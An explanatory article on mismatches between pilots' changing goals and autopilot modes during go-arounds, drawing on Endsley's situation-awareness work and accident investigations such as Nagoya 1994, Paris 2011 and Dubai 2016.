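# Goal misalignment between human operators and automation when priorities change during a mission

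## What does it mean for an operator and automation to have different goals?

Automation does tasks that a person would otherwise do by hand, such as holding an airliner on course or flying a drone between waypoints. The operator, who directs or supervises the automation during a mission, sets its goal, and it works towards that goal until its settings change. The operator's priorities can change within a second or two, when a warning comes on or a controller gives a new instruction. If the settings do not change too, the operator and the automation have different goals, and for a while the automation works correctly towards a goal the operator no longer has.

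In *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a US Air Force report on how airmen and autonomous systems should work together, Mica Endsley, then the service's chief scientist, gives the usual example of a pilot who wants to perform a go-around (abandon the landing and climb away) while the autonomy is still trying to land. The report treats autonomy as highly capable automation, so "automation" here covers both. It gives the example in one sentence and explains just as briefly that "As priorities change, goals change", so people and automation need shared situation awareness to keep their goals aligned.

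Endsley defines situation awareness as having three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Two team members share situation awareness to the degree that they have the same awareness of the parts of the situation that both need for their decisions. For example, a pilot and an autopilot both need information about whether the aircraft is landing or leaving, but the autopilot has no use for the pilot's thoughts about connecting passengers.

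Endsley's report names four things that this shared awareness must support when control passes back and forth between a person and a machine:

- Goals: both sides work towards the same ones, even as these change.
- Allocation of functions: each side keeps up with who is doing what.
- Communication of decisions: strategies, plans and actions reach the other side in time for it to coordinate.
- Alignment of tasks: each side follows what the other has done and how well it serves the shared goals.

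This is a design requirement in a planning document, not a measured result. Six years later, the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), written by a committee that Endsley chaired, still listed goal alignment among the research needs for human-AI teams.

### How an autopilot can have a goal

An autopilot's goal can be misaligned with its operator's even though the autopilot has no desires. Its mode and target values determine the outcome it works towards at a given moment, which is its active goal. The mode is a setting that determines what the automation does and how it responds to inputs. The targets are numbers, such as an altitude or a speed.

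An airliner on an instrument approach follows two radio beams. The localiser marks the centreline of the runway, and the glide path (or glideslope) marks the angle of descent. On the Boeing 757, the autopilot has a mode for each beam, according to the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2014). A separate system, the autothrottle, sets engine thrust, for instance to hold a target speed. A cockpit panel called the flight mode annunciator shows which modes are active. When the automation flies a go-around, the Flight Safety Foundation (2000) expects the pilot flying to supervise it and stay aware of what that panel shows.

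*Understanding pilot response to flight safety events using categorisation theory* (2019) describes a go-around as applying high power while changing to an upward flight path. With the autopilot and autothrottle engaged, a 757 pilot orders both by pressing a switch on the thrust levers, which replaces the automation's whole goal. The autopilot then stops following the landing beams, holds the aircraft's existing track over the ground and raises or lowers the nose to hold a speed, while the autothrottle adds enough thrust for a climb of at least 2,000 feet a minute.

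If the crew pushes the thrust levers forward by hand, the engines deliver high power, but the autopilot keeps following the landing beams. Even switching off the autopilot does not clear the landing modes, because the flight director, which displays steering commands for the pilot to follow, retains them. Once the 757 has captured both beams, the crew can clear those modes only by using the go-around switch or by disconnecting the autopilot and then turning off both flight directors.

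### Three forms of mismatch

Sometimes the automation keeps the old goal after the operator has switched to a new one. In August 2013, a controller ordered a 757 approaching Newcastle to go around because of a possible bird strike on the runway. The commander selected maximum thrust and disconnected the autothrottle, but the AAIB found that the autopilot stayed in its landing modes and the aircraft accelerated down the glide path. Its speed had risen from about 140 to 187 knots by the time he disengaged the autopilot and began to raise the nose.

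Automation can also switch to a goal that the operator did not intend. At Nagoya in 1994, a co-pilot accidentally triggered the go-around mode during an approach that he meant to complete. Although nobody's priorities had changed, the crew and the automation were again using the same controls for different goals.

A mismatch is harder to see when the operator and the automation share a broad goal but have different targets. At Bristol in June 2019, the crew of a Boeing 737 began a go-around without resetting the target altitude from the approach minimum to the altitude at which a missed approach levels off. The aircraft climbed at first, then descended for more than 30 seconds, to 457 feet above the ground, before the crew and the controller noticed (AAIB, 2020). The automation involved was the flight director. The Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Boeing 737-86N (WL) I-NEOT, Saturday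 1 June 2019* records that the autopilot had disconnected, as designed, when the crew pressed the go-around switches, and that the pilot was following the flight director's commands. On this type of aircraft, the autopilot can fly a go-around only from an approach with both autopilots engaged, as the AAIB (2021) explained in a bulletin on another 737.

The same omission can also lead an aircraft to climb too high. At Stansted in December 2023, another 737 crew started a go-around by hand with the selected altitude at 100 feet. The AAIB reported that they climbed through 3,000 feet, where they should have levelled off, and reached 4,030 feet before the pilot pitched the aircraft down into a steep descent.

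These forms can overlap. The altitude target at Bristol was left over from the approach when the mode changed, so one could call it a partial case of the automation keeping the old goal. The distinction still matters because a pilot who checks only the mode can see that it is correct and miss the wrong target beside it.

### Malfunctions, mistaken facts and bad objectives

Automation can act against an operator's wishes for many reasons besides having different goals. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) lists four questions an operator has to answer before trusting a system: whether it is working, whether it is getting good data, whether it is in a situation its programming covers, and whether its actions will meet the operator's intended goals. An autopilot can meet the first three conditions and still act in ways that don't serve the operator's goals.

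In a malfunction, the system does not do what its mode and targets specify. Pilots can find it hard to tell a malfunction from a difference in goals. The Newcastle crew were perplexed that the automatic systems had not worked as they expected, and when the co-pilot could not open the window for setting a target speed, he wondered whether there was a technical fault. Engineers who checked the system right after the incident found no irregularity. The autopilot had correctly flown its active modes, which were for a landing.

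An operator and automation can share a goal but disagree about facts. Endsley warned in a 2015 report that an autonomous system may use different sensors from the operator and interpret the data with a different model, so that the two reach very different assessments of the world. For example, a pilot and an automatic landing system could have the same goal of landing but different estimates of the aircraft's height. As a rough test, if correcting the automation's information would make its behaviour suit the operator, the disagreement is about facts. At Newcastle, such a correction would not have helped, because the autopilot had the aircraft in the right place on the beams and none of its active modes took account of birds on a runway. This distinction is presumably why Endsley lists current goals separately from the validity of the data among the things each side must perceive about the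 other.

The term "goal misalignment" can also describe an objective that was wrong from the start. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) uses it for AI systems that optimise measures such as efficiency or accuracy at the expense of human values and professional norms. Such a system is misaligned even if its owner's wishes never change, and the remedy is a better objective. In Endsley's example, landing was the right objective until the pilot changed priorities, so a better choice at the outset would not have helped. The pilot needs a way to replace the goal in the seconds available.

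### Paris, November 2011

An earlier incident matches Endsley's example almost exactly. An Air France Boeing 777 was approaching Paris Charles de Gaulle in fog, with the autopilot flying an automatic landing. At 320 feet above the ground, a caution told the crew that the landing system had dropped from its highest status to the next one down. The aircraft could still land itself, according to the French accident investigation bureau's report, *Momentary Loss of Control of the Flight Path during a Go-around* (BEA, 2014). Under the manufacturer's rules, the change only raised the minimum height for deciding to land from 20 feet to 50, but the airline required a go-around after any alarm below 1,000 feet on such an approach. The relief pilot called out the warning, and the co-pilot called "go-around". The crew now had to abandon the landing that all three had been working towards.

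Eight seconds after the caution, the captain pushed the thrust levers forward. He said he meant to press the go-around switches but pressed the autothrottle disconnect switch by mistake. He also pulled back on the control column, but too gently to disconnect the autopilot. For the next nine seconds the thrust levers were fully forward while the autopilot kept the aircraft on the glide path by lowering the nose from one degree above the horizon to about two below and trimming the tail to match. The relief pilot, who could see that the mode display still showed the glideslope mode, called out "pitch attitude". The captain and co-pilot then both pulled back, and the autopilot disengaged. For a few more seconds the captain pushed forward while the co-pilot pulled back, and the aircraft sank to 63 feet before it climbed away. The crew landed normally on the next approach.

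The downgrade in status explains why the crew changed their plan, but not why the aircraft descended. The autopilot could still land the aircraft and was flying the path its modes prescribed, which had suited everyone on board a minute earlier. The other three things on Endsley's list went wrong along with the goal. The captain had taken over the thrust and unintentionally left the pitch to the autopilot. Three people had heard the decision to go around, but the autopilot had not received it, so the engines were powering a go-around while the elevator was still following the landing path.

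The evidence for this sequence is uneven. Flight recorders timed the control movements to the second, but someone erased the cockpit voice recording by mistake before the BEA could read it, so the account of what the pilots said and intended relies on their memory. The bureau attributed the incident first to the crew's inadequate monitoring of the flight parameters. It named as one contributing factor the conflict between obeying the airline's instruction and continuing a landing that seemed safe. The captain told investigators that he had seen the ground at 250 feet, knew that a landing was possible and had planned to land. The investigators thought he probably had trouble refocusing on the go-around. For some of those seconds, the co-pilot wanted to climb, the autopilot was set to land, and the captain may not have fully switched from one goal to the other, which makes "the operator's current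 goal" less definite than Endsley's one-sentence example suggests.

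## What happens when pilot and autopilot work against each other?

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, stalled and crashed beside the runway at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. For half a minute during the approach, the co-pilot had pushed the nose down to land while the autopilot, in go-around mode, trimmed the aircraft to climb. This is the reverse of Endsley's example, since the crew wanted to land and the automation was set to abort the landing. The conflict began because the co-pilot accidentally commanded a go-around, not because priorities had changed.

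### The last 100 seconds of China Airlines 140

Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed the flight from its data and voice recorders in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). Most of the altitudes in the report are pressure altitudes, which an aircraft derives from air pressure and can differ from its height above the ground.

The co-pilot was flying, and the captain had told him earlier to do it by himself and not to ask. A few minutes before the accident, the co-pilot had disconnected both autopilots to land by hand. At about 1,070 feet, he triggered the go lever, which orders a go-around. On this aircraft, the go lever is just below the knob of the thrust lever and moves in the same direction as fingers gripping the knob. The investigators thought he had either mistaken it for the button that disconnects the autothrottle or caught it while adjusting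 the thrust. The engines sped up, the flight director changed to go-around mode, and the aircraft levelled off at about 1,040 feet, above the glide slope.

Within five seconds the captain told the co-pilot that he had triggered the go lever, and then told him to "disengage it". Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one of the two pilots engaged both autopilots. The voice recording does not show which of them did it, or why. The commission thought they may have wanted the autopilots' help to get back to the glide slope in land mode. But the flight director was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots engaged in that mode too, while the co-pilot was already pushing the control column forward.

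Over the next 18 seconds or so, the horizontal stabiliser, the large movable surface at the tail, moved from -5.3 to -12.3 degrees, close to its limit for raising the nose. The captain kept telling the co-pilot to push. The co-pilot also pulled the thrust levers back, and the aircraft began to descend again, so for a while the pushing seemed to work. He apparently pressed the trim switch several times too. In manual flight, this switch moves the stabiliser and takes the load off the column, but it has no effect while an autopilot is engaged.

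At about 700 feet, 31 seconds after the autopilots engaged, the co-pilot disconnected them. The stabiliser stayed where it was, and he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. The aircraft was slowing, and its nose was rising. At about 570 feet, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air passed a threshold, which triggered alpha floor, a stall protection that automatically increased the thrust. The A300's engines hang below its wings, so the extra thrust pushed the nose up further.

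The captain took over at about 510 feet. Still intending to land, he pushed the column fully forward and reduced thrust, but the aircraft climbed. Eight seconds later he gave up the landing and called for a go-around. By then the nose was more than 21 degrees above the horizon. Full thrust and partly retracting the flaps raised it to about 53 degrees while the speed fell. The aircraft stalled, reached about 1,730 feet, and hit the ground 14 seconds after that.

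When the captain called for the go-around, the crew adopted the goal that the lever had set for the automation 66 seconds earlier. This came too late to help, because the autopilots had been off for 22 seconds and the stabiliser was still close to its nose-up limit. The conflict had left the aircraft in a dangerous physical state that continued after the goals matched.

### How each correction provoked more of the other

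The elevators and the stabiliser, both at the tail, control the angle of an A300's nose. The pilot's column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the stabiliser. The stabiliser also tilts, and pilots and autopilots use it for trim, which means setting it so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant force on the column. The stabiliser and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so moving the stabiliser by one degree has much more effect than moving the elevators by one degree.

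Airbus had built in an override so that a pilot could regain control from a faulty autopilot. A torque limiter connected the autopilot's motor to the elevator. If the pilot pushed the column with a force of about 20 kilograms at low speed, the limiter gave way and the elevator followed the pilot's input. When the pilot let go, the autopilot controlled the elevator again. But the override affected only the elevator. The autopilot stayed engaged and kept trimming the stabiliser to hold the path its mode required.

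At Nagoya, this design produced a feedback loop. The co-pilot's push lowered the nose and kept the aircraft from climbing. The autopilot could no longer raise the nose with the elevator, so it used the stabiliser. As the stabiliser moved, the co-pilot had to push harder to hold the nose down. This still prevented the climb, so the autopilot trimmed further. The elevator was 3.5 degrees nose-down when the autopilots engaged and 8.5 degrees nose-down when the stabiliser reached -12.3 degrees. The commission identified the underlying problem as a design that allowed "two control inputs for two different objectives" at once and had no device to warn the pilot.

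The crew had few clues to what the stabiliser was doing. At first, its effect and the elevator's roughly cancelled out. The trim wheels and position indicators were beside the thrust levers, outside the pilots' normal view, and the cockpit was dark. The A300-600 originally had an audible warning, nicknamed the "whooler", that sounded whenever the stabiliser moved for long, whether or not the autopilot was engaged. During certification, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority asked Airbus to reduce excessive sounding during automatic landings. Airbus responded by removing the warning for all flight with the autopilot in command.

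Although crews often miss mode changes, this captain read the display correctly and twice told the co-pilot that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The crew apparently did not know how to get out of it. A pilot had to select both a new vertical mode and a new lateral mode, and land mode did not count as either. Pressing the land mode button, the obvious choice for a crew who wanted to land, therefore left go-around mode active, and the commission inferred that the crew had pressed only that button. The flight manual did not explain that selecting a new vertical mode alone would remove "go around" from the display while part of the go-around function stayed active.

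The BEA, which took part in the investigation because France was the country of manufacture, read the recording differently. In comments printed with the commission's report, it argued that "disengage it" could just as well have meant the autothrottle. It also thought the co-pilot had most probably engaged the autopilots himself without telling the captain. The captain's orders to look outside and push down would make sense if he believed the co-pilot was flying by hand. His remarks about go-around mode also fit this reading, because the flight director can be in that mode with the autopilots off. If the BEA was right, the captain saw a goal on the display that he disagreed with, but did not know the autopilots were acting on it.

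### Why pushing did not disconnect the autopilot

In most other modes, the co-pilot's push would have disconnected the autopilot almost at once. In 1988, the French authorities approved a modification to the A300-600 that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the column. This was less than the force needed to push the nose down against the autopilot, so the autopilot would disconnect before it and the pilot could work against each other. The Nagoya aircraft was built with this modification, but Airbus had excluded go-around mode at any height, and land mode once the aircraft was below 400 feet and following the landing path. In those conditions, a pilot who pushed hard enough still overrode the autopilot's control of the elevator, but the automatic trim kept running.

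Airbus probably made these exceptions because an accidental disconnection is most dangerous near the ground, where a pilot may be gripping the column in readiness to take over. In a 1993 bulletin, it listed fewer unwanted disconnections when the pilot took firm hold of the column as one benefit of a later change. The exceptions protected an automatic landing or go-around from accidental pressure on the column, but they also meant that a deliberate push, the most natural way for a pilot to show that the aircraft was going the wrong way, did not remove the autopilot's goal.

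The co-pilot and captain may also have had good reason to think that pushing was allowed. While the A300's autopilot was capturing the glide slope or the localiser, a "supervisory override" let the pilot assist it by applying pressure to the controls. The commission suggested that the crew wrongly believed this applied throughout the approach. The captain had also flown Boeing 747s, whose autopilot he could override, and may have expected to be able to override the A300's in the same way.

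### The incidents of 1985, 1989 and 1991

Three Airbus crews had already fought the trim in this way, and all had recovered. The commission described the incidents in an appendix.

On 1 March 1985, a descending A300-600 reached the crew's selected altitude of 4,200 feet, and the autopilot switched to holding it. The crew, who evidently believed the autopilot was off, pushed the column to continue the descent. The autopilot trimmed the stabiliser to its nose-up limit to regain 4,200 feet. The speed dropped to 119 knots, and when thrust increased, the nose rose to 24 degrees. The autopilot then changed mode and began to trim the nose down, and the captain took over a few seconds later. The conflict was between descending and staying level, and did not involve a go-around. Airbus introduced the 15-kilogram disconnection in response.

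An incident at Helsinki on 9 January 1989 resembled the later accident at Nagoya. The captain of an older A300 accidentally triggered the go-around levers at 860 feet above the ground. He disconnected the autothrottle, reduced thrust and pushed the control column forward to counter the climb, because he thought a sudden pull-up would be unpleasant for the passengers. By the time the autopilot disengaged, either through his action or for an unknown reason, the stabiliser had moved to 8 degrees nose-up. When the crew then decided to go around after all, the thrust raised the nose to 35.5 degrees and the speed fell to 94 knots. The captain began turning the trim wheel by hand, told the co-pilot to continue, and brought the aircraft back under control.

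At Moscow on 11 February 1991, a controller told an Airbus A310 to go around, and the crew selected go-around mode at 1,275 feet above the ground. The aircraft was light and climbed steeply, so the pilot pushed the column to make the climb gentler. As at Bristol, the crew and the autopilot were flying the same manoeuvre but had different targets, in this case for how far to raise the nose. This incident was the most violent of the three. The pilot's push moved the elevator to 14 degrees nose-down, and the autopilot moved the stabiliser to 12 degrees nose-up.

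At about 1,500 feet, the Moscow autopilot changed to the mode that captures a selected altitude. That mode was not among the exceptions, and since the pilot was still pushing, the autopilot disconnected. This left the aircraft at high thrust with its stabiliser far out of trim. The nose rose to 88 degrees, the speed fell to 30 knots, and the aircraft stalled at 4,327 feet. It climbed steeply and fell four times, reaching as high as 11,755 feet. The crew regained control after they reduced the thrust and unintentionally moved the electric trim. Disconnecting the autopilot is therefore a remedy only if it happens before the trim has run far. At Nagoya, too, the stabiliser had already been at -12.3 degrees for over ten seconds when the co-pilot switched the autopilots off.

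The crews in these incidents were wrong about the state of the autopilot as well as the stabiliser. In 1985 the crew thought the autopilot was off when it was on, so they saw no need to disconnect it. At Helsinki and Moscow the crews thought it was still on after it had disengaged, so they had no reason to think that correcting the trim was now up to them.

### Holding the throttles at Tahiti

Seven months before the Nagoya accident, a pilot used the thrust levers instead of the control column to override an automatic go-around. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *China Airlines Flight 140, B1816*, an account of Nagoya and related accidents, outlines the case. On 13 September 1993, Air France flight 072, a Boeing 747-400 from Los Angeles, was approaching Faa'a airport in Tahiti on a clear night with the autopilot off and the autothrottle on. At the missed approach point, where a crew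 who cannot land must break off the approach, the automatic flight system started a go-around. The pilot held the thrust levers back by hand and continued the landing.

During the landing, the lever for the left outboard engine slipped from the pilot's hand, and the automation drove it fully forward. With that engine at take-off thrust and others in reverse, the aircraft swerved right, left the runway near its far end and came to rest in a lagoon. Four people had minor injuries.

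Overriding had a different physical effect than at Nagoya. Holding a thrust lever does not gradually move another control in the opposite direction, so nothing got worse until the pilot lost his grip. But in both cases the pilot countered what the automation was doing without changing its active goal, so his override lasted only as long as he kept up the effort. The FAA likewise concludes that a pilot who has to override an automatic system for any length of time should also disengage it.

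### From "recommended" to "mandatory"

A fix for the Nagoya conflict existed ten months before the crash. On 24 June 1993, Airbus issued a service bulletin (a notice telling airlines how to modify their aircraft) that extended the 15-kilogram disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as "recommended", the second-strongest of its four categories, after "mandatory". It cited operational benefits and passenger comfort as the reasons.

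China Airlines received the bulletin in July, judged it not urgent, and decided to modify each flight control computer the next time it needed repair. The airline had sent four of these computers for repair in 1991 and eight in 1992, but it sent none between the bulletin and the accident. The commission concluded that with the modification, the co-pilot's push would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the aircraft from going so far out of trim. It partly excused the airline's decision because neither the classification nor the explanation had conveyed how serious the earlier incidents were.

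Regulators acted within months of the crash:

- Taiwan's civil aviation authority ordered China Airlines on 3 May 1994 to make the modification promptly, and the airline finished by 7 September.
- The French civil aviation authority issued a directive on 17 August that gave operators 24 months to modify the computers. Japan and Taiwan followed with directives of their own.
- The FAA's directive, effective on 2 November, allowed 10 days for revising the flight manual and 60 days for the computers.
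- Airbus reclassified its bulletin as "mandatory" on 13 December.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also made three recommendations to the FAA. It wanted operators of the A300 and A310 to train crews, immediately and repeatedly, on the danger of countering the autopilot by hand in land or go-around mode. It also wanted the autopilot to disconnect whenever a pilot applied a specified input to the controls or trim, regardless of altitude or mode, and a noticeable alert whenever the stabiliser was moving, whatever had commanded the movement.

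The second recommendation went further than Airbus's bulletin, which did not cover heights below 400 feet. The commission noted that a pilot who pushed against a go-around begun at very low height could still run the stabiliser out of trim on a modified aircraft. The BEA had recommended in June 1994 that the autopilot disconnect when a pilot overrides it in either mode, and it expected a further French directive to cover heights below 400 feet.

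The two bodies disagreed about the stabiliser alert. The commission believed that a continuous whooler would have made the crew suspect something was wrong. The BEA replied that too many alarms are a hazard, and that the alert would be unnecessary once an override disconnected the autopilot. An incident at Paris Orly in September 1994 gives some support to the BEA's scepticism. The crew of an A310 ran the stabiliser to its nose-up limit with the manual trim switch while pushing the column forward, and the aircraft stalled before they recovered it. The whooler had sounded for ten seconds. The case does not settle the argument, because an alarm may be easier to dismiss when the pilot is moving the stabiliser manually than when it sounds for no apparent reason.

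In 1994, the FAA also chartered a team to study how crews and automation worked together on then-current airliners. According to the FAA, the team's 1996 report listed problems including hazardous out-of-trim conditions that the pilot and autopilot created together, and autopilots that might attempt manoeuvres a pilot would not normally expect. The FAA later rewrote its general rules on autopilots and override.

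### Crew error or design?

The commission listed twelve factors that had caused the accident "as a chain or a combination thereof" and did not rank them. Seven concern what the crew did, understood or noticed, such as the captain's delay in taking over. Three concern the aircraft: the opposed movement of stabiliser and elevator, the lack of a warning, and the alpha floor protection, which raised the thrust at a dangerous moment. The other two are the missing modification and the failure of Airbus and the French authorities to make it compulsory soon enough. The FAA describes the investigation as focused primarily on crew error. The count of factors supports that description, but the commission also criticised Airbus in two of the seven crew factors, for where it placed the go lever and for its unclear manual.

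The case against the crew is serious. Either pilot could have disconnected the autopilots at any time with a button on his control wheel. The co-pilot did not tell the captain how heavy the column was until after he had disconnected them, and the captain did not check whether his instructions had changed the mode. The BEA argued that both pilots had time to recognise the problem from the force on the column alone, and that every pilot learns early in training to trim away such a force and to disconnect automation that behaves unexpectedly. It added that the co-pilot had practised this situation in a simulator in 1992. The commission found the exercise marked as complete on his instructor's sheet but could not establish how he had been trained in it. The captain had trained on another simulator, with a checklist that did not include the exercise.

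However, it is hard to blame the failings of individual pilots when four crews had the same conflict in nine years, after three different triggers (an altitude capture, accidental use of the go lever and an ordered go-around). Airbus's manual also gave pilots contradictory guidance. It described the override as protection against a faulty autopilot but prohibited using it on one that was working normally. A pilot whose autopilot is working normally but toward the wrong goal may well think it is faulty, as the Newcastle crew nearly did, and would then have reason to use the override when the manual forbade it.

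Skill partly explains why three of the four crews recovered, as the Helsinki captain's use of the trim wheel shows. But height probably saved the Moscow crew more than skill did. Their aircraft lost about 2,800 feet after its first stall, and the Nagoya aircraft never got higher than about 1,730 feet. The evidence fits best with a design that made the conflict likely and a Nagoya crew that had several chances to end it and missed them all.

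The two investigating bodies drew different lessons. The BEA proposed teaching all crews to disconnect the automation whenever they do not understand it or doubt that it is working properly. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission also called for better training, but considered its benefits limited because people under high stress think less well and have little time to act. It therefore asked the French authorities and Airbus to review the automation's functions, mode displays and warnings.

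## Why can a mismatch of goals go unnoticed?

The captain at Nagoya saw within seconds that the aircraft was in go-around mode. Other crews have missed such changes, and a crew can also fail to notice that a change that should have happened did not. In August 2016, an Emirates crew at Dubai ordered a go-around and the automation did not respond. Neither pilot realised this until the aircraft was sinking back towards the runway.

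### Eighteen seconds at Dubai

Emirates flight 521, a Boeing 777-300 from Trivandrum, India, had 300 people on board. The commander was flying and the co-pilot was monitoring. According to *Runway Impact during Attempted Go-Around* (2020), the final report by the United Arab Emirates' Air Accident Investigation Sector, the commander disconnected the autopilot at 930 feet to land by hand but left the autothrottle on, as the airline required. At 25 feet the autothrottle changed from holding a speed to idle, as designed, and began to pull the thrust levers back for touchdown.

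The aircraft then floated along the runway. In the last few feet the wind had shifted from a tailwind to a headwind, which added 12 knots of airspeed in about four seconds. The commander blamed thermals and pushed the nose down slightly three times to get the wheels onto the ground. The right main wheels touched about 1,090 metres past the runway threshold, but neither pilot noticed. About two and a half seconds later, the commander gave up on landing within the touchdown zone. He pressed the go-around switch on the left thrust lever and called "go-around".

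The commander at Dubai pressed the right switch, but it had no effect because Boeing designed it not to work once the aircraft is on the ground, and weight on one set of main wheels is enough to disable it. The autothrottle's active goal was still a landing at idle thrust, while the pilots wanted to climb away. This case is as close to Endsley's example as the Paris incident of 2011, although the captain at Paris pressed the wrong switch.

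At first the aircraft behaved as if the go-around had begun normally. The commander raised the nose, and the aircraft lifted off 3.7 seconds after he pressed the switch, with the flaps still in their landing position. It was climbing on speed left over from the approach, but it reached 35 feet in two seconds, about as quickly as a 777 does after a normal take-off. The co-pilot moved the flaps to their go-around setting, then called "positive climb". At 58 feet the commander called for the landing gear to come up. The tower then radioed a new altitude, which the co-pilot read back and selected. The aircraft stopped climbing at 85 feet, its speed down to 131 knots.

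The commander mistook the falling speed for a sign of windshear, a sudden change of wind. The airport's recorded weather broadcast had warned of it, and he had briefed the co-pilot on it half an hour earlier. He began the windshear drill, which happened to include the right action. He pressed the go-around switch again and pushed the thrust levers fully forward by hand. The switch now worked because the aircraft was back in the air, and the mode display changed from idle to thrust. He realised only then how little thrust the engines were producing.

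The thrust came too late. The engines need six to eight seconds to go from idle to go-around thrust, and the tail hit the runway three seconds after the levers went forward. Everyone on board survived, but more than nine minutes after the aircraft stopped, a fuel tank exploded and killed a firefighter. Boeing later calculated that the crew could still have saved the aircraft by applying thrust when the commander called for the gear, about eight seconds after he first pressed the switch. The aircraft would have sunk to 17 feet above the runway and then climbed away.

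### Why neither pilot checked the display

For most of those 18 seconds, each pilot's mode display showed "IDLE". Both pilots were looking outside, as Boeing's training manual recommends for the last moments of a landing, when the commander decided to go around. The airline required crews to call out mode changes, but SKYbrary's summary of the case, *B773, Dubai UAE, 2016*, notes an exception for landings below 200 feet. The go-around procedure didn't include these calls either.

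That procedure did require both pilots to verify that thrust was increasing, but they were to do it silently, so neither could tell that the other had skipped the check. The commander later described himself as "tunnel visioned" on the go-around. He said his hand was on the thrust levers, which move when the autothrottle adds thrust, but he did not notice that they had not moved.

Crews probably skipped the thrust check often. After the accident, the airline examined 194 go-arounds and measured the time between moving the flap lever and raising the gear, when a crew would verify thrust. The average was 4.65 seconds, and in 39 percent of cases it was under four seconds, which the Air Accident Investigation Sector considered too short to complete the check. A crew could skip it many times without consequences because the autothrottle normally responded. The investigators thought that simulator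 practice had taught the pilots to expect that response, since most of the airline's go-around exercises began well before touchdown. One exercise did include a go-around after touchdown, but the instructors switched off the autothrottle beforehand and told the trainee. The trainee then pressed the switch to confirm that nothing happened, so the exercise trained pilots to handle a failure they already knew about.

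The investigators also criticised Boeing and the airline for not training pilots in the logic that disables the switch. Knowing that logic better might have led the crew to check thrust more carefully near the ground. But the commander also wrongly believed he was still in the air, and even a pilot who knew the logic would have pressed the switch and expected it to work if he believed that.

### Go-around modes that nobody ordered

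The clue at Dubai was a word that stayed the same, but an accident in Texas on 23 February 2019 suggests that pilots can also miss a word that changes. Atlas Air flight 3591, a Boeing 767 freighter, was descending towards Houston with the autopilot and autothrottle engaged. Its go-around mode came on about 40 miles from the airport, as the aircraft passed 6,300 feet on the way down to 3,000.

Neither pilot had intended this. The NTSB thought that the first officer, who was flying, had his hand on the speedbrake lever, as the airline's procedure required. On the 767 this lever is next to the left thrust lever, and light turbulence had probably knocked his wrist or watch against the go-around switch. The switch was active because the crew had just lowered the slats for the approach. The FAA's *SAFO 21006* (2021) explains that extending the flaps or slats on a 757 or 767 arms the go-around mode.

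The autothrottle added thrust and the autopilot raised the nose to about 4 degrees above the horizon. The mode display and the engine display both showed "GA", for go-around. The captain was talking to air traffic control and setting up the approach. Neither pilot mentioned the change or disconnected the automation, and the NTSB concluded that neither knew about it.

Six seconds after the mode change, the first officer began pushing the control column forward. The aircraft was probably in cloud, where acceleration can feel like tilting backwards, and the investigators thought he was reacting to this illusion. He called out that the aircraft was stalling, although it was nowhere near a stall. As on the A300 at Nagoya, his push overrode the autopilot without disconnecting it. The aircraft dived into a marsh 32 seconds after the mode change, killing both pilots and a third who was travelling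 in the cockpit.

The missed mode change started this accident but does not explain most of it. The NTSB named the first officer's response as the probable cause, and the captain's poor monitoring and failures in pilot selection as contributing factors. It considered accidental activation of this mode rare and usually harmless. The unwanted goal was to climb, which posed no immediate danger at 6,300 feet, and a crew that did nothing for a few seconds would probably have had time to resolve the problem.

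In a third case, the crew did not discover the wrong mode until after landing, when the captain saw it on his display. On 1 September 2020, a Fokker 100 was about to touch down at West Angelas in Western Australia when its go-around mode came on. The mode stopped the lift dumpers, wing panels that help slow the aircraft after landing, from deploying automatically. The crew selected reverse thrust twice without success. The first officer then pulled the levers further and braked by hand, and the reversers and lift dumpers deployed.

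The cause of the uncommanded switch to take-off/go-around (TOGA) mode is unknown. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation summary, *Uncommanded TOGA mode activation shows how flight crews can be faced with non-normal situations* (2021), reports that engineers tested the switches, computers and autothrottle and found no fault. The crew did not believe anyone could pull the go-around triggers by accident. The soft landing caused another problem by making signals from the weight-on-wheels sensors intermittent, which delayed the thrust reversers.

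In all three cases the pilots noticed that something was wrong with the aircraft's behaviour before they noticed the mode. The Dubai commander thought of windshear, and the Atlas first officer thought of a stall. Pilots train for both hazards, and either can explain a strange change in speed or pitch. A goal mismatch can go unnoticed even when its effects are obvious, because the operator has a more familiar explanation for them.

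### How pilots miss modes in the simulator

Accident reports describe crews who failed to notice a mismatch and contain little about those who noticed in time. Experiments can fill some of this gap. In one, twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator, with several events designed to test how they handled the automation. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their actions and examined how well they understood the system.

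The pilots monitored basic flight parameters much more than the state of the automation. They often did not verify modes they had selected themselves, as at Dubai, and often missed automatic mode changes. At other times they noticed the name of a mode but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. The captain at Nagoya may have done this too, if the BEA was right that he read "go-around" without realising that the autopilots were flying it. The researchers blamed both gaps in the pilots' understanding of complex modes and displays that made the automation's state hard to see. Because they had designed the scenario to be difficult, their results are better evidence of how pilots miss modes than of how often this happens on ordinary flights.

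Three fatal accidents in 2009 and 2010 led the French investigation agency, BEA, to study go-arounds. For its *Study on Aeroplane State Awareness during Go-Around* (2013), BEA searched an international database of 20,490 occurrences for crews who had lost control of the flight path during or just after a go-around. It found 21 such events and added four from its own files, all between 1985 and 2010. It counted 15 fatal accidents of this type in that period, which killed 954 people, or 3.67 percent of all deaths in public air transport. More than a quarter of these deaths occurred in 1994, evidently at Nagoya.

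These figures are a minimum, since the database lacked at least two known incidents, including the one at Orly in 1994. Not every case involved a mismatch of goals. The BEA listed several features the events seemed to share: startled crews, a pilot preoccupied with one thing, poor communication and difficulty managing the automatic systems. It also cited a 2008 report on 50 cases by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of regulators and industry. In almost all of those cases, the crew either did not understand what the automation was doing or did not know how to correct it. Crews who responded by changing to a different level of automation often made the problem worse.

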